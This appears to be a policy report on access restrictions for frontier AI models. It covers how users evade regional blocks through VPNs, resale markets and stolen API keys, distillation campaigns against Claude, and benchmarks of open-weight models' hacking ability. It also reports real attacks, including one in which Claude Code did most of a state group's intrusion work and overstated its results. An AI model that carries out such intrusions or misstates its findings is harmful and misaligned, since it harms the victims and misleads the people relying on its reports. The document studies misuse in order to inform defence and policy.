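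| Foreigners download domestic open weights | The developer, before publication | US export rules exclude published software, and a new licence would face a First Amendment challenge | Everyone who already has a copy |
| Residents use a foreign hosted model | The provider, if it has business in the country, and its local customers | The EU AI Act covers the provider; US procurement rules can cover federal agencies | A provider that can do without the market |
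| Residents download foreign open weights | Local hosts, businesses and government contractors | Procurement rules are the easiest route; a US ban would face the informational-materials exemption or the First Amendment | Private users who keep quiet, and attackers abroad |

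## Observed evasion: what people do when a model is blocked

When a provider blocks a country, some people there still find a way to use its models. Economists had an early chance to study this in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023. The service returned on 28 April, after its developer, OpenAI, responded to those concerns.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

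*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the public GitHub activity of about 1,800 programmers in Italy with that of about 6,400 in Austria and France. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to publish a finished version of their software, but the effect then disappeared. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the programmers had lost the time looking for ways round the ban.

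The evidence for this was fragile. The two economists made 16 comparisons, testing four measures of output for programmers with and without an organisation over two periods. Only one showed a statistically significant fall, about what chance alone would produce.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days before and after the ban. They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, who did only slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing them down. Kreitmeir and Raschky have dropped their earlier 50% figure, so it is no longer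 good evidence against bans.

A newer study of the same ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that developers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. It also describes how evasion shrinks the measured effect in all this research, because people who get round a ban keep working as before. A small fall in output could mean that ChatGPT was not much help, or that many Italians never stopped using it.

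There is some direct evidence of evasion. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose 52 points on Google's 100-point index, according to the 2023 paper. The rise faded over the next three days, which could mean that people had either found what they wanted or given up. Use of one part of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose about 9% over the week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. These figures don't measure how many people regained access to ChatGPT.

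Italy was also a mild test, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout.

### Scientists in countries without access

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for traces of it in those countries' scientific writing. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of older abstracts and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals, partly by words that early ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". Then they ran the classifier on preprints, which scientists post online before peer review.

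By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22.3% of preprints from China and 11.1% of those from countries with legal access. The gap appeared before Ernie Bot, the first major chatbot legal in China, opened to the public at the end of that month.

This is good evidence that the block did not keep ChatGPT from Chinese scientists, but weaker evidence that it made no difference. Chinese scientists may have wanted help with their English more than most, and might have used ChatGPT even more without the block. Bao and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still about 2 percentage points higher where OpenAI barred it. But more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the test mostly compares China with neighbours such as South Korea. It works only if scientists in China and those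 neighbours wanted ChatGPT about equally.

Bao and colleagues also looked separately at the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT had no major rival and any AI use the classifier detected was almost certainly use of ChatGPT. They found no significant difference between countries with and without access, but there was very little use to detect. At the start of that period, the classifier flagged about 2.6% of non-computational biomedical preprints from countries with access. Before ChatGPT existed, it flagged about 2.0% of biomedical preprints, and nearly all of those must have been false alarms. If the block had halved use in those weeks, the study would probably have missed it.

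Scientists are also unusual users. Those whose careers depend on publishing in English have a strong reason to get around a block, and may be better than most people at doing so. Bao and colleagues had expected, from research on digital piracy, that a block might at least discourage casual users.

Some users respond to a block by switching models instead of evading it. When OpenAI tightened its block on China in July 2024, Chinese programmers "shrugged" and turned to open models, according to *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025), a New York Times report in The Star. The main alternative at that time came from Meta, another American company.

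### The market in resold access

American companies block Chinese users, and *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025) notes that the Chinese government has also banned foreign services such as Gemini and Claude. In practice the government does little to keep Chinese developers away from American models, according to Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. She describes a large resale market whose customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to American models. Such resellers advertise openly and take payment in yuan.

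Resold access to a blocked model typically costs 70% to 90% less than the official price, even though one would expect a block to raise the price. Part of the supply comes from fraud. Qian reports that Chinese developers claim some resellers make their real profit by selling customers' conversations as training data, but she could not verify this.

A reseller can read everything its customers send, which may include their employer's code, and customers cannot be sure which model is answering. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited such services in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). Qian reports that the audit covered 17 resellers, and that what they sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real model. Some customers who think they have got round a block are therefore unknowingly using a substitute, perhaps a worse one than they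 could have downloaded free.

The security company Team Cymru measured the market by scanning the internet for the relay servers that resellers use. Markovic (2026) reports in Help Net Security that the company confirmed 10,867 in eight days and later more than 80,000. The first batch was spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of it, so pressuring one or two hosts would achieve little. In one cluster, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays.

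Team Cymru could not see what people were using the relays for. Seventeen of the relays sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received. This might be distillation, but programmers who submit long files and get short answers could produce the same pattern.

Closing accounts does not seem to hurt resellers for long. Qian says they can replace a banned account within hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company shut down the accounts behind a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. The operator was back within days. Stricter identity checks may slow resellers down. Anthropic began asking some users for an official photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026, but Qian wrote too soon afterwards to judge the effect.

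The market also leaves records outside the AI companies. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (Chainalysis, 2026) reports that some of the money moves in cryptocurrency, which gives investigators payments to trace as well as servers.

### Distillation campaigns

The three Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused in February 2026 bought access from the same kind of reseller as the students did. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and made the laboratories' requests harder to spot by mixing them with those of unrelated customers.

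The February disclosure did not end the practice. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign that began two months after the disclosure and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

| Accused company | Accuser | Alleged scale | Company's reply when the story appeared |
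|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February 2026 | More than 13 million exchanges | None |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, February 2026 | More than 3.4 million exchanges | None |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February 2026 | More than 150,000 exchanges | None |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, June 2026 | 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in 45 days | None |
| Moonshot | White House, July 2026 | No figure | None |

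TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports the lack of replies to the February charges. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers, including Xiaomi and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation. That total may include the traffic in the June letter, so adding the two figures could count the same exchanges twice. The growth from 16 million to 151 million exchanges may reflect better detection as well as more distillation.

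Anthropic is the source for nearly all of this, with some support from its competitor OpenAI, which suspended users affiliated with Alibaba in June because it also suspected distillation. In September, CISA (the American cybersecurity agency), the NSA and the FBI jointly warned about Chinese distillation campaigns.

The White House's charge that Moonshot distilled Fable for Kimi K3 is harder to assess. Kratsios said the company had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation, according to Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Moonshot had not responded when Park (2026) published *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable*. China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries,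 according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

Moonshot had only about 18 days of general access to Fable 5 before it released K3 on 16 July. Fable 5 was on general sale for three days in June and again from 1 July. At the rate Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, Moonshot could have collected more than 11 million answers in that time, but they would probably have affected only the last stages of K3's training. Anthropic reports one case of illicit distillation from a Fable- or Mythos-class model between December 2025 and August 2026, which is consistent with what Kratsios said but does not confirm it. How good K3 is remains a separate question that depends on tests of the model.

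### Buying through a subsidiary

Some Chinese companies have obtained AI services through foreign subsidiaries, without fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they supply Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times investigation described in The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. But the list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, and export law does not stop the subsidiaries from buying AI services.

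The American developers have different policies. Google allows sales in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids customers to distil its models. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its rules. Anthropic was once open to such customers, but since September 2025 it has refused any company that is more than half owned by firms based in China or another unsupported region, wherever the company operates.

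The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) compares these subsidiaries to the ones spyware companies set up to escape export controls. It recommends that sellers find out who ultimately owns each customer and reseller. The comparison is a fair warning, but the Singapore sales are poor evidence that controls fail. No control applied to them, and OpenAI and Google knew who the customers were when they chose to sell.

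Alibaba had its own Qwen models and could legally buy from OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic is right, people affiliated with Alibaba still used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to reach Claude. That much effort counts against the sceptics' claim that the leading models are interchangeable. But a developer gathering training data may want answers from every strong model it can reach, even if those models are interchangeable.

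### From students to attackers

Criminals, like students, can buy access to Claude at a tenth of the official price, and Anthropic has found attackers who did. The casual attackers in the earlier worked example gave up AI because getting it was too much trouble. A cheap resale market removes much of that trouble where one exists. Most of the evidence comes from China, and it does not show how easily a novice extortionist in another country could find a reliable reseller.

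Attackers also risk more than students do when they rely on a reseller. If the reseller disappears, a student loses a few hours, but an attacker may lose access in the middle of a break-in, and the reseller may still have a record of the crime.

Attackers who get past a block still face the model's safeguards. In May 2026 Anthropic found that a researcher in a country it does not serve had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The regional block had failed, but the company's filters for dangerous biology had kept the researcher on two of its weakest models, which Anthropic estimated gave mostly clerical help. The platform for life scientists shows the limits of such filters, since its developer had other companies' more permissive models answer the questions that Claude refused.

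How often hosts catch laboratories is a poor guide to how often they catch attackers. A laboratory needs millions of answers on a few subjects, and hosts detect it by this volume. An attacker may need only a few thousand, with its requests scattered among those of a reseller's ordinary customers. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 separate research projects, most of them normal civilian science. A host that treated everyone who evaded its block as a threat would spend most of its time on civilian scientists.

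Counts of detected accounts don't measure how many evaders succeed. Anthropic's February disclosure doesn't estimate how many accounts it missed. If the 24,000 it found were 90% of the total, it missed about 2,700, and if they were 10%, it missed 216,000. The missed accounts probably also differ from the detected ones, because small and careful users are harder to notice. The figures don't include people who met the block and gave up, so they don't measure how many people it deterred.

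Team Cymru has given providers the addresses of the relays it found. Anthropic could check how many of the accounts behind those relays it had already flagged, which would give a rough detection rate from a sample collected independently of its own detectors. Finding people who gave up after being blocked would take a survey, preferably in a country that has just lost access, with a similar country for comparison.

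## How far foreign and open-weight substitutes fall short

The sceptics' first premise is that determined actors can get comparable capability elsewhere. Evaluators can check this by giving restricted models and their substitutes the same tasks. The best measurements are of hacking ability, and most come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models for it since 2023.

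### How evaluators measure capability lag

To estimate a capability lag, evaluators run open and closed models on the same tasks with the same limits on effort. They then find the closed model that scored about as well as the open one and count the months between their release dates.

AISI used two kinds of test for its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as attacking websites and figuring out how an unfamiliar program works. The easiest tasks are suitable for a data analyst who knows little about security, and the eight hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

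The other kind was the cyber range, a simulated company network that a model must attack without human help. In a range called The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, 4 months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, just under 7 months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released 5 months after Opus 4.5, matched it on the short tasks. AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

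That summary overstates V4-Pro's ability. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was therefore more than 7 months. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

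A lag estimate measures how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones. Today's closed models may stay ahead for a different length of time. In July, AISI could not say whether open models would soon match the large improvements in April from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the release. K3 beat GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, but fell far short of the leading American models.

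Part of the test used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each built on a recent flaw in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model is told about the flaw and has to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. It gets partial credit for milestones such as making V8 crash. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The exact benchmark scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

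| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 0 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3's 32.2% score came entirely from partial progress. For an attacker who needs a working exploit, the number of finished exploits, 0 against 20, is a more useful comparison. K3's failure to finish any of the 41 tasks does not prove that it never could, since a model with a 7% chance of success on each task would still fail all of them about one time in twenty.

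The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models' scores show what someone could do with stolen weights or a reliable bypass. The public versions have their safeguards on, and a criminal with an ordinary account would meet refusals and might be caught. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so it could be more useful to that criminal even though it is weaker.

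The test was also narrow. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the evaluators ran only some of their tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. A model that is poor at attacking a browser could still be good at attacking an office network. K3 may also have performed below its full ability in the tests. AISI had not tuned its setup for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, and thought it had probably underestimated both slightly.

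The Last Ones may also understate the American lead, because the best American models now score close to the maximum on that range. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some early benchmarks had the same problem, making GPT-5.5 look about as good as Mythos Preview because both models were close to the maximum score.

K3's result fits the usual lag. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, so K3 reached about the same level five months later. K3 was so far behind closed models because they had improved unusually fast in the spring, with Mythos Preview already averaging 22 steps in April.

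### From months to capability

A lag of a given number of months matters more when the frontier is moving quickly. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI tracked the length of task, measured in human expert time, that models complete 80% of the time. It timed experts on over a third of its short tasks and had experts estimate times for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's task length was 16 minutes. For the best model available at any given time, this length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026.

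If the doubling time is *d* months and the lag is *L* months, then

frontier task length ÷ substitute's task length = 2^(*L*/*d*)

At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best closed model can do tasks 1.8 times as long as a substitute 4 months behind can, and 2.8 times as long as one 7 months behind. If the closed model can reliably do tasks that take an expert three hours, a substitute 4 to 7 months behind can do tasks that take 64 to 100 minutes. The older lag of 6 to 10 months gives a ratio of 2.4 to 4.4, so on this trend open models have caught up somewhat in ability as well as in time.

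These ratios are rough. Leaving any single model out of AISI's calculation gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which widens the range of ratios to between 1.7 and 3.3. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, for tasks that models complete in half of their attempts. That would make the ratio 1.6 to 2.3. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than AISI's trend predicted, so the ratio may be higher against the newest closed models.

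The importance of a roughly twofold gap depends on the target. Suppose again that the closed model can handle tasks that take an expert three hours, and the substitute can handle tasks that take 80 minutes. If an expert needs half an hour to break into a company's network, both models can probably do it. If it takes two hours, only the closed model is reliable, and if it takes 20 hours, neither is. Restricting the closed model therefore protects only the targets in the middle. As both models improve, this middle range shifts to better-defended targets, and the targets it used to include become easy for anyone to break into.

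The length of the attack matters too, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. The next table shows how likely a model is to complete an attack if it has a 93% or 99% chance of getting through each step. The percentages are illustrative, and real steps vary in difficulty.

| Steps in the attack | Success at 93% per step | Success at 99% per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
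| 3 | 80% | 97% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 48% | 90% | 1.9 |
| 32 | 10% | 72% | 7.4 |

The last row is close to the actual results for K3 and the best American models on The Last Ones. The first row represents something more like an attack on a small firm with old software and reused passwords, where the weaker model does nearly as well as the stronger one.

In the earlier worked example, a restriction broke even at roughly this ratio when determined attackers did most of the damage. For short attacks, a restriction would therefore do more harm than good if losing the model made attacks on defenders about 20% more likely to succeed. For the longest attacks, it would have to make them seven times as likely to succeed.

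Attackers can also compensate for an unreliable model by trying again. With a 10% chance of success each time, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Retrying works well for a criminal who attacks hundreds of small firms and doesn't care which ones he breaches, but much less well against a bank whose security team will notice the first failure. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success rate measured there is weak evidence of how a model would perform against such a bank.

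### The December 2026 results

Closed frontier models have improved a lot since July. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network that has been through a security design review and has no planted way in, whereas The Last Ones is weakly defended and has a planted route.

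OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports.

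AISI had again switched off the safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and that the model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

Tests by another evaluator, Irregular, also show the improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% on the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

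A week after the Zero Energy results, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares Moonshot's next model with Claude Mythos 5, one of the two models in the June order. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The counts in the table come from Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) and Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

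| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network with basic protections, attacked from inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: a better-protected version, attacked from outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held". AISI ran so few attempts that one of the models could still be moderately better than the other. It also didn't test exploit development, in which K3 did badly in July, so K3.1 Pro may still be behind Mythos 5 there.

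These results help show when the sceptics' first premise became true. The security specialists who signed the open letter in June were probably right that substitutes existed for the capability that seems to have prompted the order. But no open-weight model that AISI had tested by then could carry out long attacks as well as Mythos 5. By November, anyone could download one that matched it on such attacks. If the June order had stayed in force, it would have delayed access to that level of ability by about five months for people relying on open weights.

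Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. A restriction that officials kept updating to cover the leading models could preserve a gap for longer than a restriction on a named model.

General benchmark scores can fail to reflect the gap in hacking ability. On its Kimi website, Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Someone who wanted a coding assistant could reasonably choose either. But K3.1 Pro failed all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

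CAISI found something similar in November 2025 when it tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but only 40.0% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, scored 49.5% on Cybench, so an attacker looking for a free substitute then might have done better with gpt-oss than with Kimi.

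Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to do well on popular benchmarks at the expense of general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot. Another possible explanation, according to The Decoder, is that any Claude answers Moonshot used for training would have contained little advanced hacking because Anthropic's safeguards block it.

### What it takes to run a substitute

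The best open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Clark. If each takes up half a byte, the weights alone need 1.4 terabytes of memory, about the combined memory of 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. A novice can't run that at home, but a criminal group or a state agency could buy or rent the equipment. If they rented it, the rental company would have a record of the payment.

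Most people who want to use K3.1 Pro don't need hardware to run it, because Moonshot sells access over the internet. AISI tested the model that way and paid about $42 per successful attack. But Moonshot could examine that traffic, so an attacker who wants both privacy and the strongest open model needs powerful hardware.

Open-weight models can also be very cheap per attempt. At the developers' listed prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

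Users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but they would have little need to with K3.1 Pro, which did not refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks.

### When access to a model adds little

In all these tests the model carries out the attack itself, so a more capable model succeeds at more attacks. Other kinds of harm also depend on what a person can do with the model's advice. AISI warns that its lag estimates apply only to hacking, and a biology experiment shows why extending them to other harms would be risky.

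*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is much better evidence about the effect of access than a benchmark score, because random assignment should have made the two groups similar apart from the models' help.

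A likely explanation is that laboratory work needs practical skills that people are slow to learn from written instructions, such as keeping samples uncontaminated and noticing when something looks wrong. If so, a model could answer difficult biology questions correctly and still be little help to a beginner in the laboratory. Neither restricting those models nor providing an equally good substitute would have made much difference to what these novices could do.

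The result doesn't rule out AI helping someone cause biological harm. A trial of 153 people can miss a modest effect, and this one tested models from mid-2025. Trained biologists might also benefit more than novices, because they already have the practical skills and may lack only a particular piece of knowledge.

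## Attackers and defenders in the field

Laboratory tests measure what a model can do when evaluators tell it to attack something. Real attackers also care about price, convenience and the risk of getting caught, so they may not choose the model with the best score. Most of the evidence about their choices comes from the companies and agencies that investigate attacks.

### A state-backed group that chose Claude

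In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

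The human operators chose the targets. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, often working on several targets at once. People approved the riskier steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This figure measures how much labour the attackers delegated, and is little evidence of how much more damage they did than they could have without AI. Claude also made their work harder at times by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

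Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, but this group got past its regional block. The group could have downloaded a Chinese model for free and run it in private, but it chose an American service whose owner could watch what it did. The most likely reason is that Claude was considerably better at the job. AISI estimated that open models released that year were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

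Anthropic noticed the group's sustained activity, spent ten days mapping the operation, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. It could not have done any of this if the attackers had run a model on their own computers.

This is a single case, and the same group may have used other models elsewhere without anyone noticing. The attackers mostly used free, open-source tools for testing network security, and their own contribution was connecting them to Claude. A weaker model could operate the same tools, though probably less reliably.

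### Anthropic's later cases

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The researchers also picked accounts they knew a lot about, so the percentages may not hold for other attackers who use Claude.

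Most of these 832 attackers used Claude to prepare. 560 of them developed malware with it, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Technical skill was only weakly related to the other parts of the risk score. If AI lets unskilled attackers do nearly as much damage as skilled ones, deterring casual attackers is worth more than in the earlier worked example, where determined attackers did ten times as much damage per success.

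In September 2026 Anthropic described several more ambitious operations from the previous nine months, which it had selected because they were unusual.

| Attackers | Aim | Scale, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking group with apparent state links | Espionage, mainly against Ukraine and European governments | More than 20 organisations targeted, and email stolen from at least eight |
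| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Espionage and a search for unknown software flaws | About 50 organisations targeted, and more than a dozen possible new flaws found in one month |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Data theft and extortion | Data stolen from about 200 customers of a single software company |
| One French-speaking hacktivist, who hacked for political reasons | Exposing members of a political movement | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 |
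| A Russian-speaking criminal | Extortion, then access to AI models | About 30 AI companies attacked in roughly four days |

All of these attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos up to the end of August, though it may have missed some misuse. Fable's safeguards may have put attackers off, and it had been on general sale for only about two months. Few people had access to Mythos. The attackers did serious harm with the kinds of model that the June order had left on sale, so an order that covered only the two newest models could not have stopped them.

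The last attacker in the table did want a better model. After breaking into hotel-booking and financial companies, he attacked the AI companies in the hope of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. A limit on access seems to have kept a determined attacker from the model he wanted, which would be nearly impossible if the sceptics were right. His persistence also suggests that he did not think a free Chinese model would do as well. Other outsiders did manage to reach Mythos Preview in the spring.

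Several of the attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the provider, to access Claude. The hacktivist used only other people's keys in a month-long campaign. Affiliates of ShinyHunters took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Anthropic says the thieves took these keys from its customers and never breached its own systems.

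Stolen keys are a particular problem for restrictions based on nationality. If a key belongs to an American company, the thief's requests appear to come from that company, and checking new customers' passports will not catch the thief. The provider has to notice unusual activity from an existing customer. The company may also have to pay for the requests used in the attacks.

### Cheap models and resold access

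All 832 banned accounts used Claude, because Anthropic can ban accounts only on its own service. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Other companies that host models also see only the misuse on their own services, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own hardware leaves no record with any of them. Providers' reports can therefore show that attackers misuse a model, but not what share of attackers prefer it.

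Investigators who start from the victim can see attacks made with any model. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, three officials of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. They blamed automated hacking frameworks, which let a model run a series of hacking tools by itself. Security teams originally used these frameworks to test their own defences. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the officials said attackers were pairing the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

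Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike has seen much the same thing and is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents. Eric Loui, an analyst at the company, said that older open models such as DeepSeek's worked well enough for many of these groups and that the safeguards were easy to overcome. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent given very simple instructions found and exploited a well-known kind of website flaw within 90 minutes. Johnson does not name the model used in that attack.

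This evidence from the field strongly supports the sceptics' first premise, at least for attacks on weakly defended targets. A weaker model can be enough, according to Lawfare, because open-weight models are already very useful for organising the steps of an attack. An evaluation found that the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was worse than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, but an attacker who only wants to run existing tools against known flaws can do without much of that ability.

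In the British account, neither Martin nor Johnson gives a figure for the rise, or says how many attackers used open models and how many bought resold access. The split matters for policy because an open model is a substitute that nobody can take away, while an attacker who goes to a reseller is probably still using a hosted model, perhaps a restricted one, whose provider might catch him. The resale market is large and cheap enough to supply many attackers, but its size doesn't show how many of its customers are attackers.

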